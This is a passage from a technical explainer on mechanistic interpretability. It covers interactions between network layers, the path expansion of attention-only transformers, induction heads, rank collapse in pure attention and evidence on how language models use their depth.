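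Geneticists face the same choice when they measure how mutations interact. In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) compare measuring interactions relative to one reference organism with averaging them over all combinations of the other mutations. They show that both methods are versions of the same transform, and argue that averaging may be the most informative. In the ReLU network, averaging gives f₂ an effect of 0.5.

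Up to constant factors, the averaged interactions are the Fourier coefficients that *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses for language models. Unlike the coefficients of Yan and colleagues, Fourier coefficients are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the average squared output over all masks. Apart from the constant term, each square measures how much of the variation between masks an interaction explains. In the ReLU network, the interaction between the two blocks explains only 3.7% of this variation, although it accounts for 17% of the squared size of the Möbius coefficients. Converting Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients with the formula in *ProxySPEX* multiplies by (−2)ᵏ at order k, which magnifies high orders. A Fourier analysis of ResNet-18 would probably put less weight on high orders.

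Averaging does not remove the problem of unfamiliar activations, because most masks leave many blocks off. Removing only a few components from the intact network can reduce the problem. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes such ablations in a model of cell biology. For all 20 pairs of related features, removing both had less effect than the sum of the separate removals. Tests on eight triplets suggested still more overlap. The samples are small, and these features are not blocks, but the result shows how one can detect redundancy directly by starting from the intact model.

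### Does the network route its inputs?

Yan and colleagues interpret their results as a soft form of routing. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small learned router selects which parts of the network to run for each input. A standard residual network runs every block on every input, but Yan and colleagues argue that it relies on different interactions between blocks for different inputs, so these interactions act like experts.

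To test this, they compared the sets of largest coefficients between images. They measured overlap as the number of coefficients in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the 32 largest coefficients of ResNet-18, the average overlap was 0.833 for images of the same class and 0.815 for images of different classes, compared with 0.068 for random sets. The difference between same-class and different-class overlap nearly vanished when they shuffled the labels, so it seems to be real. But it is tiny, and most of the largest coefficients are the same regardless of the image.

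The difference is larger, 0.420 against 0.325, if we measure only the logit of the predicted class. Guessing that an image has the same class as the image with the most similar set is then right 24% of the time, compared with 0.4% when using all the logits and 0.1% by chance. Much of the gap may come from the choice of logit, because images of the same class usually have the same predicted class and images of different classes usually do not.

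Some variation between inputs is also expected without routing. In a linear network, each path term is a fixed matrix times the input, so different paths can have the largest terms for different inputs, even though the network applies the same overall matrix to every input. The case for routing would be stronger if the smaller coefficients hardly mattered for a given input, but ResNet-34's predictions depend on nearly all the coefficients. Harder images also do not involve noticeably more interactions or higher orders, as no correlation with difficulty exceeded 0.09.

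The paper's abstract says that residual networks "implement an implicit form of soft routing", but its appendix calls the most defensible reading "a limited one", in which there is a shared core and a component that varies with class. The appendix's description fits the data better.

These results come from a single, very recent preprint and do not seem to have been independently replicated yet. A replication should be fairly easy because the trained networks are public. It could also settle which images the researchers used for the coefficient orders, since the main text refers to validation images and the appendix to unlabelled test images.

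### Interactions between transformer layers

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, apply the same formula to seven language models with 16 to 32 layers. They switch layers on and off only within windows of two to six adjacent layers, giving each window its usual input and running every subset of its layers. They measure the result right after the window, so the coefficient is a sum and difference of the last layer's outputs with different subsets of the window's earlier layers running. They divide the coefficient's size by that of the last layer's normal output.

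For two layers, this ratio measures how much a layer's output changes when the layer before it is removed. It would be zero if the layers were independent members of an ensemble. In the fully trained models it was between 0.52 and 0.80, so removing a layer typically changes the next layer's output by more than half its normal size. This is evidence against treating adjacent layers as independent, but it doesn't show whether the next layer compensates for the missing one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses a similar comparison to trace how skipping a layer affects later layers.

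Interactions also grow during training, especially at higher orders. The table shows the range of ratios over the seven models. The first column of ratios comes from untrained models, or from the earliest public version when no untrained version was available.

| Layers in the window | Before or early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30–0.43 | 0.52–0.80 |
| 4 | 0.05–0.12 | 0.32–0.79 |
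| 6 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.37–1.40 |

Layers with random weights already interact in pairs, so an interaction alone is not evidence of learned cooperation. The growth at higher orders is better evidence, although these coefficients too combine more outputs as the order rises.

Kim and Lim also tested whether the interactions affect predictions. They subtracted the coefficient from the stream after the window, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For comparison, they did the same with a random vector of the same size. Subtracting the coefficient raised perplexity more in all 35 combinations of model and window size. In the largest Pythia model, with windows of three layers, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. In Amber-7B, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05.

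The random vector is a weak control, since a model may be insensitive to most random directions. Comparing the coefficient with an equally large part of the layer's ordinary output would be a stronger test. Subtracting the coefficient also leaves the stream in a state the model never produces by itself, which could explain some of the most extreme damage.

The number of runs doubles with each added layer, so Kim and Lim stop at six layers. Butler and colleagues avoid this limit by sampling masks, fitting decision trees to the results, and computing the Fourier coefficients from the trees. In one experiment, they switched attention heads on and off in groups of three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the effects in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the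 same layer cannot use one another's output, so their interactions must arise in later computation or in the accuracy score, which counts an answer only as right or wrong.

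## Expanding an attention-only transformer into paths

The ReLUs and MLPs inside most blocks prevent a network's output from splitting into path terms. An attention head is nonlinear only in its attention pattern, so a transformer with only attention layers comes much closer to an exact sum over paths. Elhage and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models of this kind and wrote out every path from the embedding to the logits. Most of their models had 12 heads per layer, 768 numbers in the residual stream at each position, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They called the absence of MLPs a major weakness. The models used layer normalization, but the equations leave it out.

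### What an attention head computes

Given its attention pattern, a head works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the stream vector at each position by a matrix W_V, which reduces 768 numbers to 64.
2. At each position, it takes a weighted sum of these shorter vectors, using the weights in its attention pattern A.
3. It multiplies each result by a matrix W_O, which turns the 64 numbers back into 768, and adds the product to the stream.

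The first and third steps transform each vector in the same way, regardless of its position. The second step mixes vectors from different positions, multiplying all the numbers in each vector by the same weight. The first and third steps can therefore come before or after the second, so we can merge them into a single OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V.

For example, let the stream hold two numbers per position, with (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second. Suppose a head at a later position gives these two positions weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and its OV matrix swaps the two numbers and doubles them. Mixing first gives (0.75, 0.25), which the OV matrix turns into (0.5, 1.5). Applying the OV matrix first gives (0, 2) and (2, 0), and mixing those also gives (0.5, 1.5).

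Elhage and colleagues write this with a tensor product, whose symbol is ⊗. Stack the stream vectors into a table x with one row for each position. The head's output is then

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x,

which means: use A to mix the rows, and apply W_OV to the vector in each row. The path expansion needs only one rule about this symbol. If one such operation follows another, the two sides multiply separately:

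(A₂ ⊗ W₂)(A₁ ⊗ W₁) = (A₂A₁) ⊗ (W₂W₁).

The attention pattern comes from the QK matrix, W_QK. The score for position i attending to an earlier position j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, which depends on both stream vectors. The head divides the scores by a constant (8 for a head with 64 dimensions) and applies softmax, so the weights at each position are positive and sum to 1.

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as joining its heads' 64-number results end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head shows that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so each head can have its own paths.

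### One layer

A one-layer model applies the embedding W_E, then the attention layer, then the unembedding W_U:

(Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ Aₕ ⊗ W_OVₕ) (Id ⊗ W_E),

where Id leaves things unchanged and the sum runs over the heads h. Multiplying out gives

Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ Aₕ ⊗ (W_U W_OVₕ W_E).

With 12 heads, the expansion has 13 terms. The first is the direct path, and each of the others is a path through one head. Every matrix to the right of a ⊗ is now a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, so the terms map tokens to tokens and the residual stream no longer appears in them.

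The direct path can supply only bigram statistics, or how likely each token is to follow the current one, because it has Id on the position side. In a model with no layers, the direct path is the whole model, and training pushes W_U W_E towards the logarithms of these probabilities. In a model with heads, the heads predict some of the same statistics, and the direct path covers what they miss. The values in W_U W_E therefore depend on what else is in the model. Heads can also replace one another. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already attends to that token and has the same effect.

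The path through a head adds, at position i,

Σ Aᵢⱼ × (column of W_U W_OV W_E for the token at j),

summed over the current position and all earlier ones. The column lists how much the token at j raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token, and the attention weight Aᵢⱼ scales the whole list.

### Skip-trigrams

A head's action involves three tokens: the earlier token it attends to, the current token it attends from, and the next token whose logit it changes. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram, because any amount of text may separate the first token from the other two. In one of their examples, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Two tables hold all of a head's skip-trigrams. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score for every pair of earlier and current tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect of every earlier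 token on the logit of every next token.

The largest entries in these tables mostly describe copying. A head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's logit. Some heads partly specialize in words that the tokenizer splits. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". After an "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

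To count the copying heads, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of each head's token-to-token OV table. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and each diagonal entry here is a token's effect on its own logit. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore mean that tokens raise their own logits on average. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. Elhage and colleagues warn that this isn't proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even if some tokens lower their own logits.

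A head with two separate tables cannot store an arbitrary list of skip-trigrams. Its effect has the form

f₁(earlier, current) × f₂(earlier, next),

with no factor that depends on the current and the next token together. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Suppose a head attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.6 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and that its OV table adds 5 to "mind" and 3 to "bay" for full attention to "keep". These numbers are made up, but any others give the same pattern:

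| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| at | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The head raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" along with the two real phrases, because the second row is always a multiple of the first. The direct path could lower "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" had appeared. Two heads could avoid the error by taking one phrase each. Elhage and colleagues found many such mistakes in their models' tables and think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall. This is one of the better examples of the path expansion's usefulness, since the form of the equation explains a strange prediction.

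Elhage and colleagues also describe a one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. This is a simplification, because attention weights at a position must add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose "keep" has a score of 2 after scaling, and all other scores are far lower. The head then gives "keep" nearly all its attention. If the text also contains a token with a score of 5, the weight on "keep" falls to e²/(e² + e⁵), or about 0.05. If that second token has an OV column of zeros, its only effect is to suppress the head's output. No list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths can represent this, because the effect of "keep" depends on a fourth token. They mention this dependence in a footnote. The tables still give every score and every OV effect exactly, but they do not give the strength of a skip-trigram in a particular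 text.

### Large entries that do nothing useful

Each of the expanded tables has about 2.5 billion entries, so in practice researchers look at the largest ones. A head has only about 200,000 weights of its own, and the model cannot set billions of entries independently, so some of the large entries might be accidents.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found such accidents in a one-layer model with four heads, an MLP and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its direct path has 16.8 million entries, all computed from the 2.1 million weights of the embedding and unembedding. The largest entry for the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the entry makes the prediction worse whenever it changes the output.

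They suggest ranking entries by their measured effect on the output probabilities over a large body of text. By this ranking, the entry for "utions" falls about a thousandfold below the strongest entries for "IN", which are all sensible upper-case continuations. The entries with the very largest effects were almost always helpful. Across all the model's path tables, including those for MLP features, removing the 70% of entries with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01. An entry's size was a much poorer guide to its usefulness, although for some features the largest entries were the useful ones.

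The same model also shows a limit to reading paths one at a time. When it completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it correctly predicts "E" after "IN", but no path ranks "E" first. The direct path's top prediction is " Mrs", the attention path's is "ely" and the MLP path's is "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score, which someone who inspected only each path's top prediction would miss.

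### Freezing the attention patterns

The one-layer sum is not linear in the tokens, because the attention patterns Aₕ depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues therefore freeze the patterns. They imagine running the model twice on the same text, recording every head's attention pattern the first time and reusing those patterns the second time. With the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

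As with the frozen ReLU gates described earlier, the path terms then add up exactly to the real model's logits on the recorded text, so we can calculate how much each earlier token contributed to a logit through each head. Taylor (2024) adds in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* that the attention patterns are the only parts of such a network that act across positions. Once they are fixed, we can describe every other matrix by what it does to a single token's vector.

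The frozen model is reliable only for the text that produced it, because its terms leave out changes in the attention pattern. If we replace "keep" with "eat" in the earlier example, the frozen head still gives that position a weight of 0.6 and applies the OV column for "eat". The real head would compute a new score for "eat" and might give it almost no weight.

One can treat layer normalization similarly. Elhage and colleagues merge everything except the division by the standard deviation into the neighboring matrices. The division scales every path through that normalization step by the same factor, which varies with the text. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different layers.

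### Two layers

A second attention layer adds another factor to the product:

(Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ A₂ ⊗ W_OV₂) (Id + Σ A₁ ⊗ W_OV₁) (Id ⊗ W_E).

Here A₁ and W_OV₁ belong to a head in the first layer, A₂ and W_OV₂ to one in the second, and each sum runs over the 12 heads of its layer. Multiplying out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms:

| Path | Number | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | Id ⊗ W_U W_E |
| Through one head, in either layer | 24 | A ⊗ W_U W_OV W_E |
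| Through a first-layer head, then a second-layer head | 144 | (A₂A₁) ⊗ W_U W_OV₂ W_OV₁ W_E |

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that Dong and colleagues had already derived this structure. Ferrando and colleagues write out the smallest case, with one head per layer and the attention patterns omitted. They link its four terms to the ensemble view of Veit and colleagues.

A term that composes two heads has the same form as the term for a single head, with one matrix for positions and one for content. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If both heads attend entirely to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If each head puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token and 0.3 on the current one, the virtual head puts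 0.49 on the token two back, 0.42 on the previous token and 0.09 on the current one.

Virtual heads could do things that no single head does well. For example, a head that finds the subject of a clause and a head that finds the previous clause would together find the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues also often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do whatever such heads would be useful for. Virtual heads add no parameters, so they would suit small jobs such as carrying the tense of an earlier verb forward. These possible uses in larger models are speculative. In the two-layer model they studied, ablations by path length confirmed that virtual heads contributed little.

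A pair of heads also forms a virtual head with an appreciable effect only if the second reads from the part of the stream that the first writes to. Each head writes to at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, so the second can easily read little of what the first writes. Taylor takes this as a reason to hope that a few terms account for most of the sum, but points out that the heads of a layer together have about as many dimensions as the stream. If they all use their dimensions fully, a fair number of heads must interact with heads in the previous layer.

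### Expanding the attention scores

The expansion into 169 terms holds the second layer's attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out how first-layer heads change where second-layer heads attend. Including that effect requires expanding the attention scores as well.

As counted earlier, the score of a single second-layer head has 13 × 13 = 169 terms of its own. Each one pairs a part of the stream on the query side (the position attending) with a part on the key side (the position it might attend to):

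| Query side | Key side | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Embedding | 1 |
| First-layer head | Embedding | 12 |
| Embedding | First-layer head | 12 |
| First-layer head | First-layer head | 144 |

Each of the 12 second-layer heads has its own set of 169 attention-score terms. This equals the number of logit terms because both counts are 13². The two factors of 13 come from the two layers in the logit expansion, and from the query and key sides in the attention score.

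Elhage and colleagues write each score term as a triple, A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q and A_k describe how first-layer heads moved information on the query side and the key side, with Id where no head was involved. W describes how the two pieces of information combine into a score.

A first-layer head can thus feed into a second-layer head in three ways:

- **Value composition:** the second head copies information that the first head wrote to the stream.
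- **Query composition:** the first head changes what the second head searches for.
- **Key composition:** the first head changes how an earlier position appears to the second head's search.

Value composition produces the virtual heads in the logit expansion. Query and key composition change an attention pattern, and no single head whose pattern and OV matrix are each products of the original heads' can reproduce that effect.

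The split into 169 terms is exact for the scores but not for the attention weights, because softmax exponentiates the scores, so terms that add in the score multiply in the weight. A term that adds 3 to one position's scaled score multiplies that position's weight, relative to all others, by e³, or about 20. The effect on the output depends on the weight the position would have had without the term. Raising a weight from 0.1% to about 2% changes the output little, but the same term would raise a weight of 50% to about 95%, which changes it a lot.

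Taylor expands values, queries and keys together, treating the heads of each layer as a group. This gives ten terms for two layers: three without composition, three with one kind of composition, and four with two or three kinds at once. He notes that the expansion is not strictly true as written because of the softmax. It is a useful list of the ways two layers can interact, but adding up ten separate numbers does not give the logits.

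### Induction heads

In the two-layer models, heads use composition mainly for one purpose, which Elhage and colleagues call an induction head. Such a head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose the text so far is "The quick brown fox the quick brown". The following steps lead to the prediction of "fox":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At the position of "fox", it writes into the stream that the previous token was "brown".
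2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "brown" searches for positions whose previous token was "brown".
3. The position of "fox" matches, so the induction head attends to it.
4. The head's OV matrix copies "fox", which raises the logit of "fox" as the next token.

When the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

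The match in step 2 comes from the score term Id ⊗ A₁ ⊗ W, where A₁ is the pattern of the previous-token head. The query side holds the current token's embedding, and the key side holds an embedding that the previous-token head has moved forward one position. The term is large if W gives high scores to identical tokens. An induction head may also use a term with a first-layer head on both sides. If the query side carries the token before the current one and the key side carries the token two places before the candidate, the head can detect a longer match.

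This mechanism needs two layers, because the previous-token head has to write to the stream before the induction head computes its scores. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Unlike the single-layer models, those with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads to estimate, from the sequence so far, which symbol tends to follow which.

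To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier repetition. They also examined eigenvalues. An induction head should have positive eigenvalues in its OV table, because it copies tokens, and in the key-composition matrix W, because it matches identical tokens. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their large key composition, but they argue that this doesn't make the test circular, because a large matrix need not have positive eigenvalues.

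Taylor built the attention pattern by hand from six random vectors repeated three times, a previous-token pattern, and the identity matrix as W. The result looks like the pattern of a real induction head, so the single key-side term is enough to produce it. He points out that in a trained model one still has to check that this term dominates the other 168.

### What the logit expansion leaves out

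This prediction requires the previous-token head, but the logit expansion attributes none of it to that head. The information that raises the logit of "fox" travels from the embedding of "fox" to the logits through the induction head alone. The path through both heads leads from the final "brown" back to "fox" and then to the first "brown", one position earlier, so it carries information about "brown" rather than "fox".

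This can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the induction head at the final "brown" has a scaled score of 8 for the position of "fox" and 0 for each of the other six positions, and that full attention to "fox" would add 10 to the logit for "fox". The head's attention weight on "fox" is e⁸/(e⁸ + 6), or 0.998, so the head adds 9.98.

If we freeze the attention patterns and remove the previous-token head, the induction head still adds 9.98 to the logit of "fox". If we remove the previous-token head without freezing the patterns, its key-side term disappears, all seven scores become 0, and the weight on "fox" drops to 1/7, so the induction head adds only 1.43. The frozen experiment shows that the previous-token head supplied none of the copied content, but it does not measure that head's effect on which position the induction head copied from.

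A gradient may also miss this dependence. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, its softmax is saturated, so small changes to the scores hardly affect the weights. In the example, lowering the score from 8 to 7.9 reduces the weight on "fox" by only about 0.0002. A gradient-based method would therefore assign little importance to the token before "fox", even though the attention depends on it.

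Fully explaining this prediction requires both the logit expansion, which traces the copied token, and the induction head's score expansion, which shows why the head attends to that position. In a deeper model, the keys and queries may contain the outputs of earlier heads, and explaining those heads' attention patterns requires repeating the procedure at each earlier layer.

### The correction

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. For key composition, the score is

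‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖),

where W_OV belongs to the first-layer head, W_QK to the second-layer head, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The original diagram showed significant composition of only one kind, key composition between a single previous-token head and some second-layer heads. They concluded that most heads take part in no substantial composition and act roughly like a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

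They later found that an error in their software had affected this diagram. The program changed the order of the matrices in each product to save computing time. Reordering doesn't change the eigenvalues, apart from adding or removing zeros, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let A have a 1 in its top left corner and B a 1 in its top right corner, with zeros elsewhere. Then AB equals B and has a norm of 1, while BA is all zeros.

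The faulty score happened to measure how much a second-layer head builds its queries from the same part of the residual stream that a first-layer head moves data into. An induction head needs this overlap with its previous-token head, so the score was high for that pair and filtered out most other composition.

The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original. The link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the more elaborate matching that induction heads can do, and it does not change the mechanism described above. But it weakens the claim that this model contains only one simple kind of composition, and therefore the claim that the model is an especially clean example.

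Even the corrected scores come from the weights alone, so they measure whether one head could pass information to another, not whether it does so on real text. The entry for "utions" that Turner and colleagues found shows that a large product of matrices may serve no purpose, so one has to run the model to learn which compositions affect its predictions.

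## How much transformers depend on long paths

Elhage and colleagues saw little sign of virtual heads in the weights of their two-layer model. But 144 such heads could matter together even if each one is negligible, so they also measured the effect of removing them all at once.

### Ablating paths by length

Nothing in the running model holds the term of a virtual head separately, so researchers cannot simply set it to zero. Computing every term from the expanded equations would be very slow, and exponentially slower in deeper models. Elhage and colleagues instead run the model several times:

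1. Run it normally on a text and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The logits now contain only the direct path. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run in its place. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until the longest paths are back.

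Each repetition allows paths that are one head longer. In step 2, every head reads only the embedding, so the saved outputs contain only single-head paths. Step 3 adds these outputs to the stream. The second-layer heads then read what the first layer wrote, so their new outputs also contain two-head paths, which reach the logits in the next run.

The earlier network, whose three linear blocks multiply by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, provides a numerical example of the procedure. The input is 1, and the blocks have no attention patterns to save.

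| Run | Added to the stream | Final stream | Path lengths included |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 | 1.4 | 0 and 1 |
| Third | 0.5, −0.3, 0.13 | 1.33 | 0 to 2 |
| Fourth | 0.5, −0.3, 0.12 | 1.32 | 0 to 3 |

The differences between runs are 0.4, −0.07 and −0.01, which match the totals from listing all eight paths. A block's saved output is the sum of all the paths up to a certain length that end at that block. When a later block multiplies this one vector by its matrix, it extends all those paths at once. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore needs only 13 runs with saved patterns to cover its 2.3 × 10¹³ paths.

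In the two-layer model, adding the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues concluded that it was best to focus on the direct path and the single-head terms, especially those in the second layer. They added that virtual heads may matter much more in larger models.

The procedure measures only value composition, because every run reuses the original attention patterns. A model can therefore depend heavily on two heads working in sequence and still appear to need only single heads, as in the example of the frozen induction head. Elhage and colleagues say that variants of the procedure could isolate query or key composition.

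How much a set of paths lowers the loss also depends on which paths are already in the sum. The loss is not linear in the logits, so if the shorter paths already make the model confident of the right token, adding the longer ones can hardly lower the loss further.

### Why pure attention makes tokens alike

Dong and colleagues, who derived the same expansion earlier in 2021, gave a theoretical reason to expect long attention paths to contribute little. Because attention weights are positive and add up to 1, a head takes a weighted average of the vectors it reads, then transforms the result with its OV matrix. These averages lie closer together than the original vectors. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 1, and each gives itself a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. After one layer they hold 0.2 and 0.8, and after two they hold 0.32 and 0.68. If every layer uses the same weights, the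 gap falls from 1 to about 0.006 after ten layers.

If this continues, every position ends up with the same vector, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes one token from another. The table of stream vectors then has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

In a network made only of attention layers, without skip connections or MLPs, the collapse is much faster than in this example, because the patterns change too. Split each position's vector into a part common to all positions and a deviation from it. Two positions can attend differently only because of a part of the score that multiplies the deviation of the attending position by the deviation of the position it attends to. This difference in attention then acts on the deviations themselves, so the deviations that remain after a layer are proportional to the cube of the earlier ones. Dong and colleagues prove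 that

r_new ≤ c × r³,

where r measures the size of the deviations and c depends on the weights, the number of heads and their dimension. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three.

The bound guarantees a collapse only when c × r² is below 1. If c = 1 and the deviations have size 2, the bound allows them to grow to 8. Dong and colleagues observed collapse in many cases that the bound does not cover. Their proof also assumes that every position can attend to every other, as in the text encoder BERT, so it does not directly cover language models that predict the next token, in which the first position can attend only to itself.

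Skip connections can prevent the collapse, because the direct path carries the differences between tokens to the output unchanged. Dong and colleagues prove a fairly weak result, that infinitely many settings of the weights avoid the collapse. Their simplest example sets all the value matrices to zero, so the network copies its input. They leave a useful lower bound as an open problem.

MLPs can slow the collapse in rank by stretching the differences between tokens, but this also makes the network more sensitive to small changes in its input. "Attention is not all you need" argues that layer normalization does not help because it cannot increase the rank.

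They then removed the skip connections from BERT and two similar models, Albert and XLNet. The tokens' vectors quickly became alike, both before and after training. The MLPs did not seem to slow this, but Dong and colleagues warn that without skip connections the MLPs receive inputs very different from those in training.

### Testing paths of one length at a time

The theorem does not quite support the inference by Dong and colleagues that attention networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths. The cubic rate arises because heads compute their patterns from vectors that are becoming alike. With skip connections, heads compute their patterns from the full stream, where the tokens may still differ, so the patterns need not flatten. A long path then loses the differences between tokens only as fast as its patterns average them away. For example, two heads that each attend only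 to the previous token do no averaging.

The experiments are more direct evidence. Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer models with two or three heads per layer on three tasks:

- memorizing random binary labels for the tokens of 500 English sentences;
- sorting eight letters into alphabetical order;
- deciding which of ten points in a plane lie on their convex hull, the outline that encloses all of them.

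After training, Dong and colleagues picked random paths of a given length, added up the outputs of those paths alone, and made predictions from the normalized sum. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing. The direct path was useless too, probably because it cannot combine information from different tokens. Dong and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths".

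However, a path term that is useless by itself can still improve the sum. In the three-block network, the paths of length two add up to −0.07, far from the output of 1.32, but adding them to the shorter paths improves the estimate from 1.4 to 1.33. Elhage and colleagues' procedure would detect this contribution because it keeps the shorter paths while adding the longer ones. It is therefore the better test of whether a model needs its long paths, although the published result covers only a two-layer model.

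### Do large language models use their depth?

Neither experiment provides much evidence about large language models, which have many more layers and also contain MLPs. In these models, researchers have mostly studied whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts examined this question in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school math problems. Among 132 publicly available base models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks, even after a correction for width. But extra layers could help either by composing new results or by making finer adjustments to the same ones.

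The central experiment skips one layer and measures how much the output of every later layer changes, relative to its normal size. It uses the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so a dependence that rarely matters still shows up. Unlike the final error, this measure can show whether later layers rely on the skipped one.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers little, but affected the predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The late layers therefore seem to do useful work mostly independently of one another.

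A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effects on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on these later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So these layers mostly adjust the prediction for the current token and rarely compute results that later tokens use.

This is evidence against paths that go through many late layers in sequence, but not against long paths in general, since a path can still go through many layers in the first half and then one in the second.

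Part of the explanation may be that layers' outputs become much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the model, so removing a late layer changes the next layer's input very little. Kim and Lim found that removing a layer changed the next layer's output by more than half its normal size, which seems to conflict with this. But their ratios summarize whole models and could hide a difference between the first and second halves.

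Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. If a model solves a problem in steps, and each step needs the previous step's result, problems with more steps should depend on later layers. For 20 examples at each level of difficulty, they averaged the positions of the layers that influenced later tokens, weighting each layer by the size of its influence. This average did not increase with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. This makes it unlikely that the models add a layer of computation for each step, but it does not rule out composition that always takes place in the same layers.

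*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tests whether a deep model computes anything that a shallow one does not. It trains linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth match best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. However, the paper tests only one pair of models, and a linear map that predicts well on average could miss a small but important result that only the larger model computes.

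There are exceptions. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, and a layer around the middle then gathered much of their output. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use later layers for later steps, but fine-tuning an existing Llama model on arithmetic hardly changed how it used depth. Transformers with residual connections can therefore learn sequential computation, though ordinary language training may not encourage it. This evidence comes from a few examples inspected by hand.

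### Many layers for each function

Liu and colleagues, who found that part of the loss falls roughly as 1/depth, compare averaging and smooth refinement with a third possibility, which they call compositional assembly. In compositional assembly, each layer would build more abstract features from the previous layer's features. Simple tokens should then need fewer layers, and their stream vectors should stop changing early.

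Liu and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410m by measuring the angle between the stream vectors before and after each layer. The first and last layers turned the vector by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees each. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made fairly even changes. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, but the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents rather than easy cases. In deeper Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/depth.

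An angle measures how much a layer changes the stream, but not whether the change depends on the results of earlier layers. A model that composes features in a long series of equal steps could give the same angles, so these measurements are weaker evidence against composition than the skipping experiment.

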